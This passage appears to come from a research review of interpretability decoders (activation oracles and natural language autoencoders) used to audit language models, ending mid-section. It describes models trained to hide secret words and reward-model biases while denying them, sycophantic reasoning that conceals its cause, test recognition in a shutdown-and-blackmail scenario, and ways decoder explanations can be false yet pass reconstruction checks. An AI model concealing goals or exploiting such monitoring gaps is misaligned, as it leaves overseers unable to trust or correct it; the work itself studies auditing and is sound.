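That result contradicts a general reading of Li and colleagues' work, that decoders only ever report their own knowledge. But the oracle's individual answers are still unreliable, because at 14% accuracy about six in seven are wrong. The oracle's low score may partly reflect how weakly the target models' activations encoded the facts. After fine-tuning, the target models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

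The PersonaQA facts are not strictly privileged, since anyone can get them by asking the fine-tuned model. The secret words that the oracle named 21% of the time are closer to privileged, because the models had learned to withhold them and the words never appeared in the data used to teach the game. Another set of models had learned to treat the user as male or female while denying that they knew the user's gender. Oracles trained on LatentQA alone identified the gender 91% of the time with the best learning rate but only 65% with the second-best, where guessing would give 50%. Black-box methods could also extract these secrets, for example by having the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three tasks.

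The third task is weaker evidence about whose knowledge the oracle used. Its target models received a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The encoded instruction was in the prompt, so an oracle that recovered the prompt could have decoded it without using the target's knowledge.

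### Secret words and the base rate

The number of words a decoder gets right needs to be compared with a baseline, because the decoder can produce the correct word without reading it from the target's activations. "Moon" is a common word, so a decoder may guess it, particularly when the text is about riddles or secret words. If the target has been giving hints, a decoder that recovers the hints can also work out the word from them.

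Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, dealt with both problems by keeping the text the same and changing the secret word. They trained three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They then applied the publicly released NLAs for the original models, unchanged, to the copies. Across the twelve copies, explanations named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions.

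The comparison uses the positions in the chat template and the user's message, where the three copies of a model read the same tokens. None of the prompts contained any of the three words. Torrielli and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so random sampling cannot explain any differences.

| Original model | Names its own secret | Names either of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
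| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The right-hand column is the base rate. In the weakest case, Qwen, each wrong word appeared at an average of 1.4% of positions, so a word was still almost nine times as common when the model was hiding it. The NLA and the text were the same in all three cases and only the target's weights changed, so the difference must have come through the activations.

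Torrielli and colleagues present this as something that text inversion cannot explain, and they are right about the choice of word, but not clearly about the rest of the explanation. At one position in a prompt that asks for the secret word, the NLA described the "moon" copy's activation as educational quiz content listing trivia about the moon. The prompt contained no trivia, and the explanation did not mention that the model was hiding anything. The word came from the target, but the verbalizer seems to have made up the setting. An auditor who didn't already know the secret would have had to notice that the moon kept coming up to work it out.

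Base rates can also differ greatly from word to word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 20 secret words for each of the same four models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's at the same position and had an NLA describe the difference. For most words, the NLA named the secret much more often when the model was hiding it. But it often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whichever word the model was hiding. A study that tested only the "book" model would have reported a high success rate that gave almost no information about the model.

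They used the same check after training NLAs further on activation differences, with a reward for naming the secret. For Qwen, mentions of the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on models held out from this training, while mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. The low rate of wrong words suggests that the NLA had not simply learned to list more nouns. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

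An auditor with a single suspicious model can't compare it with nineteen others that hide different words. The nearest substitute is the same model from before the suspect training, if someone has kept a copy. The auditor can run the same decoder on both versions with the same text, and the earlier version's results give a base rate for whatever the decoder finds in the later one.

The successes and failures so far may be compatible. In all the successes, the answer was something the decoder could already name, such as "moon" or a real board game, and the activation only had to indicate which. Li and colleagues' fantasy facts required the decoder to report things it had not learned, and it reported none of them. This suggests that a decoder can report which of the two models' shared concepts an activation indicates, but not a concept that only the target has. The comparison is loose, though,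 because the studies used different decoders and different training.

### A decoder that inherits the answer

Decoders often start as copies of the model they are meant to audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a decoder in an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and test whether auditors can find it. The target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on text that included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a bias toward chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

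An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target with various sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one that included chocolate, and applied an NLA to the response. The NLA's explanations described the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they found features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

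When the researchers ran the NLA on nine prompts of their own, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?", its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, which the NLA's training text did not mention. But the verbalizer and the reconstructor had both started as copies of the target, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these starting weights "have implicit knowledge" of the documents. The same problem arose in Li and colleagues' experiment in which both models had learned the fantasy facts, because the decoder's answers did not show whose knowledge it was using.

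A difference between layers suggests that the activations did contribute. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Earlier work on the same target had likewise found a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint but not in later layers. Inherited knowledge alone doesn't easily explain the difference, because the NLAs at both layers would have inherited the same knowledge. Still, the activation might have held only part of the content, something like "graders favor this", and the verbalizer might have added the name of the study from memory.

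How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. The verbalizer could have learned about the Oxford study only from the target's weights, so an explanation that names the study is good evidence that the target knows about it. That is close to what the agents had to find in the game, and their conclusion was correct. The explanation is much weaker evidence that the target was thinking of the study when it added the chocolate. An auditor needs evidence of what the target was thinking to determine why it did something, or whether it suspected a test in a particular conversation.

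Two swaps would help to separate these possibilities. First, an NLA initialized from the target could read activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts. If it still named the Oxford study, the name would be coming from the verbalizer. Second, an NLA initialized from ordinary Haiku 3.5 could read the target's activations. It would be unlikely to name a study it had never encountered, but if it began to mention biased graders when the target wrote recipes, that content would have come through the activations. Both swaps look practical because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

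### Oracles that miss a trait they share

Activation oracles seem to be worse at recognizing a target model's secret when they share the target's knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, published in July 2026, trained versions of Qwen3 8B to give hints about one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the activations of those versions. For models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen gave the exact secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret did so only 35% of the time.

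A linear probe could still identify the word from the failing oracle's internal states far more often than chance, so the oracle had the information but lost it before producing its output. Removing the oracle's training updates from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word. The failure was also specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The oracles were often confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor could not have relied on low confidence to detect the errors.

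The paper doesn't make clear whether the oracle inherited the target's tendency to keep secrets. Its main text describes each oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, while its appendix describes all of them as additions to the original Qwen3 8B that differ only in the activations they trained on. If the appendix is right, the oracles could not have inherited this tendency, and training on the activations was enough to create the blind spot. The effect was also much smaller with models trained to refuse outright, and all the oracles had trouble reading those models' secrets.

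In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a similar blind spot for traits that involve no secrecy. They used small OLMo 2 models, some with a preference for Italian food and others with a fixation on military submarines. Oracles built on an Italian-food model were consistently worse than an oracle built on an ordinary model at detecting that preference, even in models that had acquired it through a different training method, but they were about as good at detecting the submarine fixation. Oracles built on a submarine model showed the opposite pattern. The same thing happened with secret words on Gemma 2 9B, the model that Karvonen and colleagues had used.

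Fornasiere and colleagues offer an explanation, which they describe as a simplified intuition. Suppose the activation for a prompt $x$ is roughly

$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + d(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average activation, $d(x)$ reflects the topic of the prompt, and $q(x)$ is the contribution of the trait. The oracle's training questions are about the topic, and their answers never mention Italian food unless the text does. If $q(x)$ is present throughout training, the oracle is penalized whenever it brings the trait up, so it learns to ignore $q(x)$ just as it ignores $\mu$. An oracle trained on an ordinary model has never met $q(x)$ and has not learned to ignore it.

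If this is right, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles may have found the secret words because they had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, a fact the researchers stressed and one that looked like a disadvantage. The explanation also suggests that NLAs should be less prone to the problem, at least for traits that vary with the prompt. An NLA earns reward for describing anything that helps to rebuild the activation, including the strength of $q(x)$. Describing a trait that was equally present in every activation would earn nothing, because the reconstructor can add a constant without needing a description. That could be why the NLA in the auditing game mentioned reward models when comparable oracles might not have, but the targets and the training were too different for the results to settle it.

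Both oracle studies tested extreme cases, in which the trait was fully present from the start of the oracle's training. Fornasiere and colleagues note that real traits may develop gradually, and they leave weaker traits to future work.

### Which weights to start from

When the target acquired a fact or trait in a known stage of training, the best starting point for the decoder is a version of the model from before that stage. That version cannot already contain the fact, so an explanation that mentions it is evidence about the target. It has also had no chance to learn to ignore the trait. Applying the decoder to the earlier model's activations gives the base rate at which explanations mention the fact or trait.

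An NLA made for an earlier version of a model works on a later version only if the two are similar enough. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well NLAs for the original models rebuilt the activations of fine-tuned ones. For the secret-word versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the fraction of variance explained rose by about 0.1. For those of Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by about 0.31 on prompts about the secret word. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, had changed too much for the original NLA to be usable. An auditor can make this measurement before relying on any explanation, because it doesn't require knowing what the target is hiding.

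A decoder taken from further back, or from an unrelated model, would share less with the target, but present methods can't get one to read the target's activations well. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, whereas a Llama decoder had scored between 0.41 and 0.84. Even if a decoder from a different model family could read the activations, it would still have common knowledge, since Ministral also contains facts about the dollar.

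Some traits may arise in pretraining or build up over several stages, so every readable ancestor may share them. A decoder's failure to report such a trait is poor evidence that the target lacks it. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how an oracle performs when it starts from the exact model under study, which would at least show how large the blind spot is in cases where the answer is known.

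Recognizing a test is one such case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start the NLAs for Claude models from snapshots taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. By then a model has been trained on a lot of text about benchmarks and safety tests, and some NLA explanations mention SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A decoder started from an earlier snapshot would still have learned what tests look like, so if it can recover enough of the text from the activation, it can recognize the test on its own.

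## Recovering the input text and reasoning onward from it

A decoder can recover the input text from an activation and answer from that text, without using any other information about the model's state. Researchers call this text inversion. Alternatively, the target model may have already computed a conclusion and stored it in the activation, and the decoder outputs that conclusion.

Suppose a target model reads "What is 38 × 7?" and mistakenly computes 256 instead of 266. A decoder that reads the target's conclusion will write 256, while a decoder that recovers the question and does the multiplication itself will write 266. If the target had multiplied correctly, both decoders would write 266, and an auditor could not tell which had produced the explanation. Both decoders also need the activation, so one that fails without it may still be recovering only the input text from it.

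### How much text an activation gives up

Recovering the exact input text is straightforward with the target model's weights and its activations from every position. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm starts at the first position and tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the given activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the search never has to go back, and the number of trials grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

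Explanation decoders don't search in this way, but a trained model can come close to recovering the input text in a single pass. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 8.8 million passages to write out the input text from activations at layer 15. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Texts rebuilt from the activations at all positions scored 95. The best model for rebuilding text from a single activation scored 13, and its sentences usually had the right structure but often lacked the key words.

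They then gave the rebuilt text and a question to an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on activations. The questions came from the benchmark on which a text-only model had already matched the LatentQA decoder.

| Question | LatentQA decoder, given activations | Ordinary Llama, given rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.59 |
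| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Answering from the rebuilt text and using the decoder both averaged 0.64. The rebuilt text did at least as well on four of the six kinds of question, and the decoder did better on the two about athletes. With a single activation, answering from the rebuilt text averaged 0.31. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 when it had 32 attempts at each question, but only about 0.10 with one attempt. Rebuilding the input text and answering from it would be enough to explain most of the decoders' scores, though these results don't prove that the decoders work this way.

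Deliberately reconstructing the input text can even work better than training a decoder to answer questions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) trained a model to rebuild texts of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation, and rewarded it for reconstructions that let a separate model answer questions. The separate model never saw the activation or the original text. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly answered 62.5% of questions about the gist and 62.3% of questions about details. The best question-answering decoder correctly answered 45.4% and 53.1%, and an activation oracle 38.0% and 46.5%.

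The inverter in that comparison was a small Qwen3 model, so a decoder from another family can recover text from Llama's activations. Li and colleagues' Ministral decoder largely failed to do this. The margin may overstate the method's benefit, because the same model answered and judged the questions in both training and the final test. In 37% of the reconstructions, at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats. But using two steps lets an auditor read the reconstructed text and see whether a wrong answer came from the inversion or from the reasoning afterwards.

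NLAs have less room to copy text outright. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations quote sentences from the input word for word, but an explanation is shorter than most of the texts used in training, so it cannot reproduce most of them in full. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that read 12 consecutive positions instead of one, and its explanations shared runs of 11.2 tokens with the text on average, up from 2.8. The length limit applies only to what the verbalizer writes, so it may still recover more of the text internally and use it to decide what to write.

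Inversion can still be useful to an auditor. Torrielli and colleagues applied NLAs to prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to divert the model from its task. The NLAs produced explanations about the attack 13 to 66 times as often at positions inside the hidden instruction as elsewhere in the same message. This helps locate an attack, but the attack is in the text, so the explanations don't show whether the model recognized it as an attack.

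### Tasks that the text does not settle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five evaluations they used to track NLA training. To show that a decoder reads more than the input text from activations, researchers need questions that the recovered text can't answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes three such tasks, and the released oracles for Qwen3 models performed at or near chance on all of them.

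In one task, the target had to answer arithmetic problems without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict each answer from the activations just before it. The oracle kept predicting the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. An oracle could have succeeded by recovering the problem and doing the arithmetic itself, but this one evidently did not.

Another task used questions on which Qwen3 32B changed its answer when the prompt mentioned the user's preference. The model's written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60, on only 20 prompts. A linear probe reached 0.77, but the researchers measured this on the probe's training data, so the score is weak evidence that the activations held the information.

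For the remaining task, the researchers removed a key fact from some puzzles. One version of a swimming pool puzzle gave the pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle activations for the same phrase from both versions. The oracle classified the two the same way in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

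The oracle did better at explaining why a model had stopped to reconsider, but mostly by repeating nearby words. In one case, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the oracle correctly mentioned the identity. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to check the last digit instead, the oracle's answer changed to match, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the activations it had read. Across 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword in this way.

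Bauer and colleagues revised some of these findings in June 2026 with AObench, a set of evaluations that includes versions of the same tasks. They attribute much of the near-chance result on sycophancy to the oracles' bias toward answering "No". That bias may not explain all of the difference between 0.60 and the 0.83 they measured, because both figures are AUROCs, which don't depend on a decision threshold. However, 20 prompts allow only a rough estimate.

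They also found that the oracle needs activations from enough positions. On a five-point scale for explaining why a model reconsidered, it scored 1.26 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it scored higher than Qwen3 8B did when answering the same question from the full text.

AObench includes a test like the one with the neutral phrases, in which the oracle receives activations for identical tokens from different contexts and has to give meaningfully different answers. Retrained oracles did much better on this test than the original ones. If the answer changes with the context, the oracle must have recovered more than the tokens at those positions. But attention carries information forward from earlier text, so the oracle may have recovered some of that text instead of reading the model's conclusion about it.

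A stricter comparison is to train another copy of the model the same way as the oracle, but with the full text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once, early in the project, and the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider the result strong evidence. If it holds up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but would offer no advantage to someone who already has the text and only wants to monitor the model.

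When a model reads a multiple-choice question with a hint about the answer and chooses the hinted option, even the complete transcript doesn't show whether the hint caused the choice. Researchers test this by running the model again without the hint. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a linear probe detected from the activations of two models whether the hint had caused the answer. NLA explanations of the same activations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could infer little about its effect once the evaluation ruled out a shortcut based on knowing the right answers.

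Bazzani and Mossing built a similar test for Qwen3 8B, and scores stopped improving after the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt. The probe's success on two other models suggests instead that the activations contain information that the NLAs leave out, unless the probe detected something that only correlated with the hint's effect.

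### Mathematics without written reasoning

Mathematics makes the problem harder because the text contains everything a decoder needs to work out the answer. In 2026, researchers gave about 900 competition problems to Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the problems came from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. The models had to answer immediately, and an NLA described the activation at the last position before the answer. The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B.

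Some explanations look like a record of the model's working. Problem 533 asks for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma correctly answered 2, and the explanation contained the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some irrelevant material. All three also appeared in explanations from several nearby layers. The problem contains neither 14 nor 7, so the verbalizer could not have copied them from the text, and either it or Gemma did the subtraction.

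The researchers could not rule out that the verbalizer invented the reasoning in its explanations. They had language models make up reasoning from only the problem and the target's answer, and the activation could be reconstructed from this text about as well as from the NLA's explanations. An NLA that recovered the problem and guessed the answer could therefore receive about the same reward by inventing the steps between them.

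The explanations also rarely accounted for Gemma's mistakes. Gemma answered 763 problems wrongly, and a grading model found a reasonably clear account of the error in only two of the explanations. One was for problem 549, which asks for the smallest positive $n$ such that $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The explanation mentioned pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, so Gemma apparently confused two kinds of problem.

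This explanation is weaker evidence of reading than it looks. An accurate solver would have no reason to bring up Carmichael numbers, but anyone who knows that the answer was 561 can guess the confusion. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed it easily without the explanation, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts to make up an explanation from the problem and the answer. The researchers also edited this explanation and used it to steer Gemma, and a later section discusses this kind of test.

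The oracle gave clearer signs of solving problems itself. When it received activations from the problem text, it wrote a solution even when Qwen3 8B's answer was completely wrong. At other times it wrote a coherent solution to a different problem, sometimes ending in the same number as the target's answer. Some of these invented solutions misled the grading model, which gave them high scores for coherence.

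### Reading or computing

The researchers point out that NLA explanations garble the mathematical problems badly, which suggests that correct intermediate values came from the target model. But the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down and compute the values from that. They add that it isn't clear how to sharply distinguish values the verbalizer computes from values it reads.

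This is difficult partly because all reading involves some computation, since even a linear probe multiplies and adds. A target model may also store a result in pieces. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features for numbers ending in 91. Suppose other features recorded only that the answer was a little under 500. A decoder that wrote "491" would read both pieces and combine them, and the target may or may not have combined them already.

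A workable test is whether explanations match the target's conclusions, including its errors, more closely than they could if they were based on the text alone. The conditional form of usable information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C \mid T)$, measures how much the explanation $Z$ helps predict the target's conclusion $C$ beyond what the text $T$, which includes the target's answer, already provides.

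Suppose the target model computes 38 × 7 as 38 × 5 + 38 × 2 but wrongly takes 38 × 2 to be 66, so it answers 256. A reader who sees only the question and answer might give that slip a probability of 1/16, which corresponds to 4 bits of surprise. If an explanation mentions 66 and raises the reader's probability to 1/2, the surprise falls to 1 bit, so the explanation has supplied 3 bits about the model's working. If it instead mentions 76, the correct product, it doesn't help the reader identify the error. By this measure, the reference to Carmichael numbers adds little, because a reader could already guess it from the answer 561.

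The reader has to be at least as capable as the decoder. If the reader could not multiply, a decoder that did the multiplication itself would appear to have read the product from the target. Bazzani and Mossing's own mathematics evaluation doesn't meet the criterion, because it checks only whether an explanation mentions a method that is plausible given the problem and the answer. A decoder could supply such a method without reading it from the target. Scores on that evaluation rose early in training and then fell, while the activations rebuilt from the explanations kept getting closer to the originals.

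Applying the criterion also requires knowing where the target went wrong. Problem 200 asks for the remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4. The explanation correctly said that the remainders repeat every six terms, which leads to 3, but Gemma answered 2. The verbalizer may have added this fact, or Gemma may have had it at the layer the NLA reads, about two thirds of the way through the model, and made a mistake later. Linear probes at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1", though the researchers had little data for fitting them.

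An experiment could avoid this ambiguity by training one copy of a model to use a false rule, such as a wrong formula for slopes. The original model's NLA would read activations from both copies on the same problems. If the explanations gave the false formula only for the copy that had learned it, text inversion could not account for the difference. Torrielli and colleagues' experiment with three secret words already has this design, but it tests whether an NLA can name a word, not report a chain of reasoning.

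### When explanations beat the document

The best evidence against the suspicion that NLAs only restate recovered text comes from an experiment in which the explanations were more helpful than the text. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to use a document to identify something about its author. They used three collections of documents and removed any that stated or directly implied the answer.

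| Documents | Number | Attribute | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 901 | Author's age | Three age groups |
| Prose from 1700 to 1920 | 996 | Period of writing | Three periods |
| Essays in English | 849 | Author's native language | Nine languages |

Bazzani and Mossing tried 32 wordings of each question. Qwen answered each version twice, once from the document and once from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. Bazzani and Mossing describe the attributes as latent knowledge, which the model recognizes because it helps predict the next token, but which the assistant has probably not learned to state.

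That interpretation is plausible because a writer's first language affects word choice and grammar, so keeping track of it would help a model predict text. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently done so when it began to answer English prompts in Russian. An assistant may also be bad at answering a question about something its activations represent well.

But the verbalizer had an advantage over the Qwen model that read the document. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on activations from 100,000 documents, paired with descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, had written from the text. Those descriptions may well have mentioned periods, genres and kinds of author. The verbalizer could have learned from them to infer a period from old-fashioned phrasing that it recovered from the activation. Also, when Qwen read the explanations, it saw eight samples for each position,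 so it could look for claims that recurred.

The warm start is unlikely to account for the whole result, because scores on all three attributes rose sharply during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, when Sonnet was no longer supplying descriptions. The reward then depended on reconstructing the activation, so naming the right period or language probably helped with reconstruction. But the activation might have contained the writer's characteristic phrases, and the verbalizer might have inferred the attributes from them.

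Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the documents, so the text contained the evidence. The explanations made that evidence easier for a more limited reader to use. They would do this whether the target or the verbalizer had made the inference.

Researchers could also train another copy of Qwen to write Sonnet's kind of description directly from the document, then test whether those descriptions help as much as the NLA's. If they do, the NLA's benefit could come from practice at describing texts, without any special information from the activation.

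Researchers could also look for cases in which Qwen is wrong about the author. Suppose a Korean student wrote an essay, but Qwen continues "In my country," with references to Japan. If the NLA's explanation describes the writer as Japanese, it probably reflects Qwen's incorrect prediction. If it describes the writer as Korean, the verbalizer may have made the inference itself. Bazzani and Mossing scored answers against the true author, so their evaluation would count "Korean" as correct and "Japanese" as an error.

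Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer has less room to infer because it receives only one activation. This seems partly right, since much less text can be recovered from a single activation than from a full set, but how much it limits inference depends on how much detail the inference requires. A verbalizer needs the exact numbers to solve a competition problem, and NLA explanations often lose them. But it needs only the general character of a text to guess the writer's native language or the age of the prose, and Zhao and colleagues recovered the gist of short texts from one activation more than 60% of the time. Recognizing a test may also require little detail. If a verbalizer recovers only that an engineer plans to shut down an AI, and that the AI has found something to blackmail him with, it already has enough information to guess that the scenario was constructed.

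## What rebuilding the activation from its explanation does and does not check

Every NLA has a built-in check that activation oracles lack. Its reconstructor, a model, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation's text alone. If it succeeds, the text must carry what was in the activation. But success doesn't show what else the text contains, or whether the text means what a reader takes it to mean.

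### What a good reconstruction shows

Because the reconstructor works only from the explanation, the data processing inequality applies again. With $H$ for the original activation, $Z$ for the explanation and $\hat{H}$ for the rebuilt activation,

$$I(H;\hat{H}) \le I(H;Z)$$

If a verbalizer wrote the same paragraph about every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than output the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0. Real NLAs do far better. Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for comparing a rebuilt activation with the wrong original. The reconstructor scored 0.84 when given the NLA's explanations, but only 0.27 when given the source text instead. Part of that gap exists because the reconstructor was trained on explanations rather than ordinary text, but Dingeto judges that this doesn't explain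 most of it.

The inequality doesn't limit what else an explanation contains or require any of the explanation to be true. Suppose the verbalizer describes one of the four invented people by writing "This is Reck, who comes from Chile." The reconstructor can use the name, ignore the country and rebuild the activation perfectly, even though Reck comes from Peru. Now suppose the verbalizer leaves out the names and gives everyone the wrong country: Peru for Varn, Kenya for Reck, Japan for Lund and Norway for Quill. Each country still identifies one person, so a reconstructor that has learned the pattern can reach an FVE of 1 from explanations that are all false.

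*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a general proof. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as one that swaps "French" and "Portuguese" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer (AV) applies the relabelling and the reconstructor (AR) undoes it, then

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

The rebuilt activations and every score that depends only on them are the same as before, but a person reading the explanations would get the language wrong. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out. The proof shows that such a pair of models is possible, not that training tends to produce one. NLA training also includes the penalty for departing from the warm start's wording, which discourages gibberish but would do much less to prevent the verbalizer from swapping one plausible claim for another.

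Explained variance is also a poor measure of what an auditor cares about. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance in its activations, explanations that never mention the suspicion lose at most 0.01 of FVE, so training does little to encourage mentioning it. Most of the variance may come from more mundane information. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3 8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLAs for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. The models and layers differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a respectable FVE evidently doesn't require any interpretation of the model's state.

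### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain the gap by distinguishing between identifying a state and describing what it does. They imagine an explanation made up of a report that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and an interpretation of the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The report may be enough to locate the activation, in which case the reconstructor does just as well without the interpretation. Replacing the interpretation with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words happened to move the rebuilt activation. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness's description can pick out a suspect without establishing what the suspect did.

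They present this as a limiting case, and actual reconstructors may be more sensitive. If a model's activations differ between softening bad news and simply apologizing, a clause that names the right motive could help rebuild them. A correct description can therefore score better, but reconstruction can't distinguish it from a wrong description that produces the same rebuilt activation.

An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares the two abilities directly, using 96 conversations processed by Qwen2.5 7B and 93 processed by Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect and then eight rivals, each with one or two claims changed. For example, a rival might say the user asked about copyright when the question was about trademarks. Various monitors then ranked the accounts, using the NLA's explanation as evidence.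 Shuffling the evidence between conversations gives each monitor a floor, and its score measures how far it got from that floor towards a perfect ranking.

When the wrong accounts described other conversations, monitors for Qwen gained 58% to 74% and could usually find the right conversation. But when the wrong accounts were close alternatives to the right one, a language model reading the explanations gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model gained 92% to 100% when it read the transcript, so the task itself was easy.

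Some of this failure may come from omissions rather than false statements, since an explanation describes one activation in a few sentences and the rivals may differ on something it doesn't mention. Either way, a reader can learn from an explanation roughly which text the model was processing but still be unable to tell a true account of that text from a false one.

### How often the claims are true

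Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the accuracy of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from the explanations, sorted them by specificity and compared each one with the text. For a passage on Korean history, a claim that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty is about the theme, and a claim that it mentions a man called Jungjong is about a named entity. About 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For example, the NLA cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean historical source, for a text about Korean records that did not mention it.

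Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted the claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting a related one worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns held on average but were noisy in individual texts, so they regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

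Šekrst and Geld read the same ordering as evidence that the reconstructor responds to closeness, not truth. If it measured truth, they argue, it would not matter whether a false claim was related to the text. The *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* helps because it directs the reconstructor towards Korean records, whether or not the passage cites it. True claims help most because they are usually the closest. This reading fits the results better, but deletion still has some value because closeness and truth often go together. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's thoughts.

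Deletion can also make a useful claim look useless. If an explanation mentions Korean history in three places, deleting one mention may not change the reconstruction, because the reconstructor still has the other two.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training might be expected to reduce the number of false claims. But the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat, and Šekrst and Geld take this as confirmation that reconstruction does not push explanations towards accuracy. The trend may be worse in smaller models. Lek and colleagues saw the rate rise in three of them, and another group's NLA for Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate during reinforcement learning.

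### Starting an NLA on false explanations

That group tested how far training corrects the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B normally and others on altered descriptions.

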